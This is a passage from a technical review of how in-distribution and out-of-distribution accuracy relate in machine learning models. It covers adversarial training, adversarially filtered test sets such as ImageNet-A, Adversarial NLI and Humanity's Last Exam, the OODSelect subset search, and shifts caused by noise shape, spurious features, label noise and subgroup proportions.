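The last term is the small random deviation from Theorem 1. The middle term is the part of the attack's effect that ID robust accuracy does not account for. It is zero when α = 1. With the simulation's values of α = 0.7 and γ = 1, it is only 30% of the loss between clean and robust accuracy.

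For the classifiers with 100 and 10,000 equal weights, the resulting OOD robust accuracies are 79% and 46%. A line based on ID robust accuracy predicts 80% and 58%, so it is still 12 points too high for the second. A line based on clean accuracy would predict the same figure for both.

The real lines also have exceptions. Under Gaussian noise, robust accuracy fell by an average of 9 points, but it fell by 46 for one 2022 method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. Over all the shifts and unfamiliar attacks combined, that method dropped from 22nd place to 57th. For robust accuracy on individual datasets, R² was lowest for impulse noise (0.81) and Gaussian noise (0.86). Li and colleagues also found that the weaker correlations weakened further when they excluded poor models, because the models that deviated from the line were mostly among the best. A high R² over a wide range of models can therefore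 overstate how well the line distinguishes between the best ones.

Unfamiliar attacks changed the ranking most. A 2020 model by Pang and colleagues ranked 70th on the attack it had trained against, with 53.8% robust accuracy, but kept 46.2% on average under the six unfamiliar attacks. The model that ranked first on the familiar attack fell from 70.8% to 35.8%. Robust accuracy under one limit therefore poorly predicts robustness to changes that the limit does not cover.

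### Adversarial training under natural shifts

Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst small change to each image, but it may not help with images from a different source. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often transfers little or not at all to natural shifts in ImageNet data.

High accuracy under ordinary shifts does not require adversarial robustness either. In the results of Li and colleagues, a 2021 model trained to withstand corruptions has 1% robust accuracy but averages 83.5% accuracy on the shifted CIFAR-10 datasets, compared with 76.0% for the model with the highest robust accuracy.

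Adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy on some shifts. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. On clean images, the adversarially trained networks are only 5 to 9 points less accurate than the ordinary one, far too little to explain the gap on foggy images. Yet Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training improves accuracy on average across all the corruption types in the dataset.

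Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offer a mechanism for some of the harm. They distinguish core features, which determine the correct answer, from spurious features, which merely tend to accompany it, as a blue background accompanies aeroplanes. In a linear model that predicts a number, they show that adversarial training minimises the average of

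(|error| + ε × the size of the weights)²,

where the size is ‖θ‖₂ for an ℓ2 attack and ‖θ‖₁ for an ℓ∞ attack. Suppose a core feature and a spurious one always have the same value in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each, and its predictions in training will be identical. Splitting the weight lowers ‖θ‖₂ from 1 to 0.71, so training against ℓ2 attacks favours using the spurious feature. It leaves ‖θ‖₁ at 1, so training against ℓ∞ attacks has no such preference. If the spurious feature has larger values than the core one, however, it needs less weight to have the same effect, and ℓ∞ training favours it too.

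A model that has learned to rely on the background will do worse when the background changes. Moayeri and colleagues tested this with 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures, two norms and five values of ε. On ImageNet-C, where corruptions affect both objects and backgrounds, OOD accuracy was a roughly constant fraction of ImageNet accuracy for all the networks. On ObjectNet, which has photos of household objects in unusual positions and settings, that fraction was lower for the adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

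This comparison of fractions is not conclusive, because adversarially trained networks have lower ImageNet accuracy, which can lower the fraction by itself. The ordinary trend may therefore account for some of the shortfall on ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues have more direct evidence from four other datasets that test how much a network relies on the background rather than the object. Adversarially trained networks also relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did on these datasets, and the effect was larger for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞ training.

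## Test sets selected by the errors of models

The makers of a test set can lower a model's measured accuracy without altering any inputs, by choosing which examples to include. In adversarial filtering, they run one or more reference models on a large pool of labelled examples and keep the ones the models get wrong. The test distribution D′ therefore depends on the reference models' errors.

### ImageNet-A

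Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A, an image dataset of this kind, in four steps:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and downloaded images with matching labels or tags from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ten crops of each image. They deleted the image if the networks got any crop right, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
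3. They limited how often each kind of mistake, such as confusing a Persian cat with a lynx, could appear.
4. Graduate students picked clear images that showed only one of the classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 dragonfly images. The second step left 8,925, the third left 1,452, and the students kept 80 of those. The finished dataset has 7,500 images. They estimate that the students classify about 90% of these correctly, which suggests that most of the labels are correct.

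Networks do far worse. On ordinary ImageNet images from the same 200 classes, they usually reach 90% or more. Random guessing gives 0.5%.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| VGG-19 | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

AlexNet is much less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images, yet the two score almost the same on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found this pattern across the models in their testbed. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet images of the same classes, the points bent sharply at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. They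 call this bend a "knee" and attribute it to filtering the images by ResNet-50's errors. On datasets without this filtering, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models were slow to close the gap.

### Why the line bends

Let P be the pool before filtering and g the reference model. The accuracy of another model f on the filtered set is the probability that f is right given that g is wrong:

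acc_filtered(f) = (probability under P that f is right and g is wrong) / (1 − acc_P(g)).

Suppose model g gets 60% of the pool right, so the filtered set is the 40% it gets wrong. The accuracy of model f on this set then depends on how many of g's errors it shares.

At one extreme, the models are ordered in Mania and Sra's sense, so their errors are nested. A model with 50% accuracy on the pool gets nothing right that g gets wrong, so it scores 0 on the filtered set. A model with 80% accuracy gets right the same 60% as g and another 20% of the pool. That is half of the filtered set, so it scores 50%. Writing a for the accuracy of f on the pool and r for that of g, the general rule is

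acc_filtered(f) = 0 if a ≤ r, and (a − r)/(1 − r) if a > r.

At the other extreme, f's errors are independent of g's, so selecting examples that g gets wrong does not change f's accuracy. The two models still score 50% and 80%, as they do on the pool, and the trend stays linear.

With nested errors, the slope above the bend is 1/(1 − r), which is 2.5 when g has 60% accuracy and 10 when g has 90%. Networks like ResNet-50 get about 90% on ordinary images of these classes, so the second figure applies to them. It is close to the rise that Taori and colleagues observed, at least 8 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy. The agreement is rough because their horizontal axis is accuracy on ImageNet, not on the web images that Hendrycks and colleagues filtered. They also chose in advance to split their fitted line at ResNet-50's accuracy, so the fit is not independent evidence of where the bend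 is. The 15% confidence rule should move the bend to a slightly higher accuracy, since it also removes some images that ResNet-50 only just got wrong.

The Gaussian model covers the cases between the two extremes. In this model, the cosine between two linear classifiers' weights equals the correlation between the noise in their outputs, so it determines how much their errors overlap. The next table again assumes that g has 60% accuracy on the pool.

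| Accuracy of f on the pool | Filtered score at cosine 0 | At cosine 0.5 | At cosine 0.9 | With nested errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 17% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 66% | 52% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 88% | 88% |

The models in the second row all have the same accuracy as g on the pool, but their filtered scores range from 0% to 60%. The points form a bent curve if all the models resemble g about equally, but they scatter if some resemble it much more than others, as they also do under a shift aimed at one model's weights.

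Similarity matters less for models much better than g. At 95% accuracy on the pool, the most similar and least similar models are only 7 points apart.

The errors of image networks seem to be close to nested. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to give a ResNet-50 different errors by training it first on Places365, a large collection of scene images, and then on ImageNet. It scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A, slightly worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. Fine-tuning the ordinary network on 80% of ImageNet-A also failed to help, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%.

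### Questions written to defeat a model

Adversarial NLI, a language benchmark that Nie and colleagues published in 2020, consists of examples that people wrote to make a model fail. The task is to decide whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. The writers saw at once whether the model had labelled their example correctly. They worked in three rounds, against BERT-Large in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, and before each new round the developers retrained the model with the examples collected so far.

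In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a range of language models on two ordinary natural language inference datasets and tested them on Adversarial NLI. About half of the models were at chance on the first round, and nearly all were at chance on the later rounds, except for the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model.

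RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the two rounds of Adversarial NLI written against it. Guessing would have scored higher, so lack of ability alone cannot explain the result. The writers had found examples that lead RoBERTa-Large to choose a wrong label. Phang and colleagues had fine-tuned their own RoBERTa-Large without any Adversarial NLI examples, so the effect carried over to a new copy of the model.

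*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects, with short, checkable answers that a quick internet search does not supply. The test was meant as a harder replacement for tests such as MMLU, on which leading models already scored above 90%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that experts contributed the questions, which then had to pass automated difficulty checks against frontier models before other experts reviewed them.

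Scores have risen quickly. *ReThinker* (2026) reports scores below 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 3, and about 25% for Grok 4. In February 2026, *Watson & Holmes* put the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38%.

When a model is used to screen questions in this way, a low score shows only that experts can write questions with known answers that the model fails. The score is not an estimate of the share of all expert questions the model would fail, because the screening removed many that it could answer. It also cannot be compared fairly with the score of a model that was not used in the screening.

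A model used to screen questions can score above zero when tested again, because language models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose a model has no chance of answering half of the submitted questions and a 50% chance of answering each of the rest, so its average accuracy is 25%. If the test makers keep only the questions it fails on one attempt, they keep all of the first half and half of the second. The model will then score about 17% on a new attempt. Another model with the same 25% average, but with strengths unrelated to the first model's, would still score 25%.

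Part of the rise from below 10% to 38% could therefore come from newer models having different weaknesses from the models used in screening. Filtering can also magnify a real improvement. In the nested example with a 60% reference model, a gain from 60% to 80% on the pool becomes a gain from 0% to 50% on the filtered set. But the newer model's 38% is a fair measure of its performance on these questions, because nobody removed the ones it could answer.

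### How the choice of reference model changes the ranking

Phang and colleagues tested filtering itself with 18 language models and four existing datasets. MNLI and SNLI use the same task as Adversarial NLI, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The researchers used each model in turn as the reference model.

They used an algorithm called AFLite, which works as follows:

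1. Fine-tune the reference model on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random part of the remaining training data.
3. Delete the examples that more than a set share of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round deletes few examples.

Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite so that it never trained the simple classifiers on the test examples. They also trained the models they evaluated separately from the models used for filtering, and averaged the results over several runs.

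Stronger reference models generally produced harder test sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest DeBERTa model filtered it. On both MNLI and SNLI, models scored about 35% to 45% after strong filtering, only slightly above chance, and their order changed considerably. On the two multiple-choice datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied with the reference model.

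Some of this reordering is probably noise. If 18 models are spread evenly over ten percentage points, neighbours are only 0.6 points apart. On a filtered set of, say, 1,000 examples, the standard error of a 40% score is 1.5 points, so chance alone would change many of the ranks. But Phang and colleagues also found an effect specific to the reference model, which this noise can't explain because it would be the same whichever model was used for filtering. When a model was tested on a set filtered with its own pretrained base, its rank almost always fell, often by several places, and never rose. The only exceptions were among the weakest models, which had little or no room to drop.

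Phang and colleagues therefore advise against using the reference model to judge how difficult a filtered dataset is. They suggest combining a diverse set of reference models to spread the disadvantage more evenly among them. However, these models could still be at a disadvantage compared with models outside the set.

Filtering also raises the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose that 2% of the labels in a pool are wrong, and that the reference model gives the true answer to all of those examples, so the test counts those answers as errors. If the reference model's measured accuracy is 90%, 2 of every 10 examples kept are mislabelled. If a stronger reference model has a measured accuracy of 96%, half of the examples kept are mislabelled, and a model that always gave the true answer would score only 50% on the filtered set.

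The MNLI and SNLI results are consistent with this. Five people labelled each test example, and the stronger the reference model, the less those people agreed about the examples that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether such examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or simply hard. Using several reference models would not fix this, because agreement was low with all of the strong ones.

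### The case for filtering

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that ordinary test sets are too easy. ImageNet photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and spurious features such as the background are often enough to classify them. Removing the images that a network gets right removes many of the easy ones. Training methods that work well on artificial changes can also do little for accuracy on ImageNet-A. For example, a method that copies the textures of paintings onto training images had greatly improved accuracy on corrupted images, but it raised ImageNet-A accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

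A filtered set can also reduce the number of labels that experts need to check. Suppose errors are nested and the reference model has 90% accuracy on the pool. Two newer models with 92% and 96% accuracy on the pool would then score 20% and 60% on the filtered set. All three models classify the other nine-tenths of the pool correctly, so those examples don't help compare them. With a pool of 10,000 examples, experts could check only the 1,000 in the filtered set and still measure the full difference between the models.

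It is less clear whether filtering keeps a test hard for longer. Taori and colleagues point to Swag, a test of commonsense reasoning whose makers had filtered it against existing language models. The best model scored 59% when the test came out, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models. Humanity's Last Exam has stayed hard for longer, but its questions also require expert knowledge, so screening alone does not explain the difference.

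### Selecting examples to reverse the trend

ImageNet-A and Adversarial NLI are designed to lower accuracy, and any change to the linear trend is a side effect. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead select examples to reverse the trend. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches an OOD test set for a subset on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

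A test subset can reverse the trend only if it includes examples that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong. Such examples exist because real models' errors are not fully nested. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) cites a case in which large networks were less accurate than small ones on minority groups in the data, apparently because the large networks memorised more. It also describes how a spurious feature can mislead networks consistently. In CIFAR-10, for example, a plane over the sea resembles a ship because ships usually have the sea behind them.

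OODSelect starts from a table with one row per model and one column per OOD example, containing 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The user sets the number of examples to select, S. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Give every example a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Compute each model's weighted OOD accuracy, and put the ID and OOD accuracies on the probit scale.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation R between them, which runs from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising line.
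4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower R, with a penalty if they do not add up to S.

The weights usually end up close to 0 or 1, so they determine which examples are in the subset. Checking every subset would be impossible, since even 100 examples have more than 10³⁰ subsets.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. They used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to tune the procedure and the remaining 20% to measure the reported correlations. For each test set, the next table shows the largest subset they found with R at −0.3 or lower. The second-to-last column gives R for the same number of examples, chosen because models misclassified them most often. The last column gives the rank correlation on the selected subset, which uses only the order of the models.

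| OOD test set | R on the full set | Examples selected | R on the selection | R on the most misclassified | Rank correlation on the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
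| VLCS, everyday photographs | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Random subsets of the same sizes kept an R of 0.79 or more, so taking a smaller sample does not itself break the trend. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their abstract that the selected subsets sometimes contain more than half of an OOD set, but in this table that is true only for the chest X-rays. The trend was also already fairly loose on some of the full sets. An R of 0.80 means an R² of 0.64, well below the R² of 0.99 that Miller and colleagues found for re-collected CIFAR-10 images.

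Salaudeen and colleagues say that using ranks does not change their conclusions, but in two of the seven cases, the sketches and the slides from hospital 5, R is negative while the rank correlation is positive. A few models with extreme accuracies may therefore be responsible for the negative R in these two cases, without a general reversal of the models' order.

### Hard, mislabelled or misleading examples

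Salaudeen and colleagues compare their subsets with the most misclassified examples to check that they have not just selected hard or badly labelled data. The two selections give very different results for the X-rays, the comments and the hospital 4 slides. The difference is small for the other two datasets. R is −0.33 against −0.23 for the everyday photographs, and −0.40 against −0.22 for the wildlife images. The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.18, so difficulty could explain much of the result on these two datasets.

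This comparison does not fully rule out wrong labels either. Four of the seven test sets have two classes. In a two-class task, a model that gives the true answer 80% of the time scores 20% on examples with reversed labels, and one that gives it 90% of the time scores 10%. Better models therefore do worse on such examples, which is the pattern OODSelect selects for. Ranking examples by number of errors mixes the mislabeled ones with hard ones that nearly every model gets wrong, so the most misclassified subset can have an R near 0 even when many labels are wrong.

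This explanation could hold even for large subsets, because a subset can be much larger than the group of examples that reverses the trend. It therefore doesn't require 77% of the X-ray labels to be wrong, which is hardly plausible. Suppose that better models do worse on a group of 100 examples, producing a perfect falling line. Adding 900 examples that every model gets right moves the models' accuracies closer together but keeps their order. The correlation stays the same in plain accuracy and changes only slightly on the probit scale.

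In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". For the X-ray subset at the upper end of that range, R is −0.46, so better models tend to do worse, but the ranking is not completely reversed. A smaller selection of 30,000 X-rays, 42% of the set, comes much closer to a complete reversal, with both correlations at −0.99. Even there, the reversal applies to average accuracy over the subset, not to each patient.

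Salaudeen and colleagues used the patients' records to look for a medical pattern in the X-ray subset. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest area. Patients in the "Pleural Other" category made up 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full set, a statistically significant but modest difference. For the ordinary photographs, they asked language and vision models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

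### How much such a search would find by chance

With tens of thousands of examples to choose from, a search can produce a strong negative trend even from pure noise. Suppose that every answer is right or wrong at random, with no relation to the model's ID accuracy. Across 1,080 models (60% of the 1,800 X-ray models), about half of the examples will by chance have a slightly negative correlation with ID accuracy. Each correlation is typically only about 0.03 in size, but all of them are negative. Averaging more than 35,000 such examples cancels most of the other noise and produces an R of about −0.98 between accuracy on those examples and ID accuracy.

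In this example, the expected R is 0 for models that were not used in the selection. The final measurement must therefore use separate models, and this kind of chance alone cannot explain the strongly negative values in the table.

However, the test models are still similar to those used in the selection, because both groups contain the same architectures, often with the same pretrained weights and only different settings. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the X-ray experiment with entirely different architecture families in the two groups, such as ResNets in one and vision transformers in the other. The correlations weakened, but the conclusion held.

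A subset that reverses the ranking of one population of models need not do so for models trained differently. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, on the selected subsets without training them for the tasks. Models with higher ID accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on the subsets too, with R between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn that this does not prove the models robust, since the ID images and the subsets may both be new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

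Evaluating separate test models also cannot establish that the distribution shift caused the reversal, because the same reversal can occur on a subset of ID data. Suppose the best possible classifier has 90% accuracy on D because a tenth of the examples lie on the wrong side of the ideal boundary between two classes. A model that guesses gets half of that tenth right. As models approach the ideal boundary, their accuracy on D rises from 50% to 90%, while their accuracy on this tenth falls from 50% to 0%. Separate test models would show the same reversal, even though the labels are correct and there is no shift or spurious feature.

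Running the same search on held-out ID data would give a baseline for this effect. If it found equally large subsets with a reversed trend there, the reversal on OOD data would be weak evidence about the shift. Comparisons with random OOD examples, the most misclassified OOD examples, and the OOD images least similar to the training images cannot provide that baseline. The last comparison does show that distance from the training images alone is a poor explanation for the reversal, since the least similar images mostly kept a positive correlation.

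AutoBencher (2024) applies a related idea to language model benchmarks by searching for datasets that rank models in new ways. A new ranking may reveal a real weakness, such as a subject in which an otherwise strong model does badly, or it may be a product of the search. Suppose two models would each answer 70% of questions correctly on every subject, with independent errors. On a test of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 9 points. Across 100 such tests, a particular model's largest lead would be about 23 points on average. New questions on the same subject would distinguish a real weakness from a lucky selection, because only a real gap would be expected to persist.

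## Departures from the line that nobody chose

The linear trend can break even when nobody chose the shift with the tested models in mind. The Gaussian model gives a line because the noise keeps its shape from D to D′, the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned, and the models have learned nothing about the shift. Each condition can fail without anyone intending it.

### Noise with a different shape

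Real data vary much more in some directions than in others, so Miller and colleagues also consider noise with a covariance matrix Σ instead of σ²I. A linear classifier's ID accuracy in probits is then θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ). Suppose that D′ leaves the class means alone and adds white noise, which has the same standard deviation s in every direction. The noise variance in the classifier's output rises from θᵀΣθ to θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖², so

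Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) / √(1 + s²‖θ‖²/θᵀΣθ).

When Σ is σ²I, the divisor is the same for every classifier and the points form a line, but an uneven Σ makes the divisor larger for classifiers that rely on directions in which the data vary little. Noise with covariance κΣ restores the line because it divides every classifier's probits by √(1 + κ).

The next table shows this calculation for two coordinates, a wide one with a noise standard deviation of 1 and a narrow one with 0.1. Each coordinate alone gives 90% accuracy. The white noise has s = 0.3, and the matched noise has the same total variance.

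| Coordinates the classifier uses | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, white noise | OOD accuracy, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide only | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| Narrow only | 90% | 66% | 88% |
| Both, weighted for the best ID accuracy | 96.5% | 78% | 95% |

Under white noise, the best classifier on D is much less accurate than one that was 6.5 points worse on D. Miller and colleagues note that ridge regularisation, which penalises ‖θ‖², is an effective remedy in this setting. The best classifier on D gives the narrow coordinate ten times the weight of the wide one, and the penalty discourages such large weights.

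In a test on CIFAR-10, researchers added two kinds of noise of similar magnitude to the test images and ran the same models on both. The linear fit between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones had an R² of 0.44 with white noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so the differences between them vary little, and white noise affects those differences most.

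Changing only the shape of the noise recovered most of the line, which is good evidence that covariance matters. But covariance can't be the whole explanation, because fog gives a nearly straight line without any covariance matching, and every corruption gives a straighter trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, a difference Miller and colleagues don't explain.

This cause is fairly easy to check. A researcher can compare the covariance of the inputs before and after the shift without any labels or models, and one who controls the noise can also repeat the test with covariance-matched noise.

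### Camelyon17

Camelyon17-WILDS contains images of small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. The training images come from three hospitals and the OOD test images from another. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Nobody picked the test hospital to make a model fail, yet Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. That range spans 1.64 probits, more than three times the 0.47-probit drop that the targeted shift caused in the model it targeted in the simulation.

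The spread remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs, so it is not just luck in individual runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

Miller and colleagues also suspected that the images are too alike. Patches from one slide or hospital resemble each other, so a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together. If 10,000 test images are 100 distinct images copied 100 times each, the standard error of an 80% score is 4 points instead of 0.4. To explore this, they built artificial versions of CIFAR-10 from a small number of images and many altered copies of each. Reducing the variety of the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy far more than reducing the variety of the training set did.

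A small effective test set could explain a 45-point spread by itself only if the set were worth about fifteen independent images, assuming the spread covers four standard errors. Testing the same models on slides from more hospitals would help separate the explanations. Scatter caused by a small effective test set would change from one hospital to the next, while a model with a real weakness should keep doing poorly wherever the relevant feature changes.

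The staining itself may be one such weakness. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that traces of how a hospital stained or collected its samples can help a model in training and hurt it elsewhere.

### Features that predict the label only in training

Suppose a model classifies pictures of two kinds of object, and the background matches the object in 90% of training images. The model can identify the object itself with 80% accuracy, or go by the background. It uses the background for a random share of images and the object for the rest. The table shows its accuracy when the background matches the object in 85%, 70% or 10% of the images in D′.

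| Share of images judged by background | ID accuracy | OOD, background right 85% of the time | OOD, 70% | OOD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 82.5% | 75% | 45% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 70% | 10% |

In the last two columns, higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. But if all the models use the background for half of the images and differ only in how well they recognise objects, the trend is positive again. Improving object recognition from 80% to 90% raises ID accuracy from 85% to 90% and, in the last column, OOD accuracy from 45% to 50%. The same D′ can therefore produce a rising or a falling trend, depending on how the tested models differ.

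Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases on Camelyon17 where OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. The inverse trend appeared within nearly every group of models that shared an original network. It came mainly from differences in the number of passes, although the ID accuracies covered only a narrow range.

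They then trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that rewards models for relying on different features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies and made the falling trend obvious. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy increased further.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the falling trends because they tested too narrow a selection of models. To show this, they plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all ten starting networks on one graph. The falling trends disappeared into a vertical band like the one a larger study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported. To recognise this cause, researchers need to plot models from each starting network separately and include several stages of training.

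Teney and colleagues used standard training methods on five further datasets and found inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy, to varying degrees, on four. One was Waterbirds, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. On Waterbirds and a dataset of research papers, ID and OOD accuracy often peaked at different stages of training, so choosing models by ID accuracy would have discarded the more robust ones.

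Some of these shifts are deliberate. The makers of Colored MNIST coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label in the training data, and in one version they reversed this relation in the test data. They needed to know that networks tend to use colour, but not any particular model's weights. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do badly on the reversed data while remaining accurate on the rest. Adding training data in which colour had a weaker relation to the label, but in the same direction, left a large gap in accuracy, whereas adding data with the relation reversed brought the worst accuracy much closer to the others. If accuracy recovers when the training data include the reversed relation, the feature probably caused the drop.

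### Label noise and irrelevant features

*Accuracy on the wrong line* describes a way for ordinary data problems to reverse the trend. Its linear model has signal features, which determine the label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features, by a random amount for each input. The result needs three conditions on the trained classifier:

- The classifier uses n nuisance features, with weights whose sizes lie between w_min and w_max.
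- The average shift works against these weights. If wᵢ is the weight of feature i and νᵢ its average change, then −Σwᵢνᵢ/Σ|wᵢ| is at least some positive number A.
- No input that the classifier assigns to the positive class has a score above n × w_min × A.

The shift lowers the score by at least n × w_min × A on average, which is enough to turn a positive answer into a negative one. If m is the highest positive score and s limits the random variation of the shift in each feature, the probability that a given positive answer changes is at least

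1 − exp(−n(w_min × A − m/n)² / (2s²w_max²)).

Suppose the weights have size 0.1, with A = 0.25, s = 0.5 and m = 1.5. With 100 nuisance features, the average shift lowers the score by 2.5, and at least 86% of positive answers change. With 200 features, nearly all of them change. With 50, the average shift lowers the score by only 1.25, so the third condition fails and the guarantee does not apply.

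Label noise increases n. If a training label is wrong, the signal features point to the other answer, so a classifier that fits every training example must use the nuisance features to memorise that example. With a larger dataset and the same error rate, there are more wrong labels to memorise, but the classifier also learns more about the signal, so ID accuracy can rise while OOD accuracy falls.

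The paper confirms this in a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the training labels flipped. But the shift moves each nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of the trained classifier's weight on that feature. This is an adversarially chosen shift, of the same form as an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, so the simulation does not show that an unselected shift would have the same effect. The positive trend gradually returned as the shift was rotated towards a right angle with the classifier's weights.

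The paper argues that exact right angles are unlikely and that even a slight misalignment is enough, but the second claim is true only if the scores are also low. In the example with 100 features, a shift of the same size with random signs would typically change the score by 0.25 instead of 2.5, and it would be as likely to help as to hurt.

The experiments on images are better evidence for unselected shifts, because their test data do not depend on the trained weights. For Colored MNIST, the researchers labelled digits by whether they were below 5, flipped some of the labels, and trained networks of different widths until they made no errors on the training data. Colour matched the label in 35% of one part of the training data and 70% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data, which had no flipped labels. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated at low levels of label noise and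 negatively correlated at high levels.

They also altered a set of satellite images so that the region predicted the label in 90% of the training data, then trained about 400 networks on it. The OOD images were the later ones from FMoW-WILDS, where Miller and colleagues had found a clear linear trend for networks trained on the original data.

| Training data and method | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
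|---|---|
| Region predicts label, clean labels, all training examples fitted | Positive |
| Region predicts label, noisy labels, all training examples fitted | Negative |
| Region predicts label, noisy labels, not all fitted | Positive but weaker |
| Region does not predict label, noisy labels | Almost none |

Changes to the training data, not just the test data, can therefore cause a departure from the line. The experiment used extreme label noise, with a probability of 0.5, so it does not show how much noise would cause a departure with an ordinary dataset. Correcting the noisy labels, or stopping training before the network memorises them, directly tests for this cause.

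### Curves between subgroups

D and D′ can also contain the same kinds of example in different proportions. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six such datasets. In the training distribution, 90% of examples belonged to a majority group and 10% to a minority group, while the test distribution was evenly divided. This gives

ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

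OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy.

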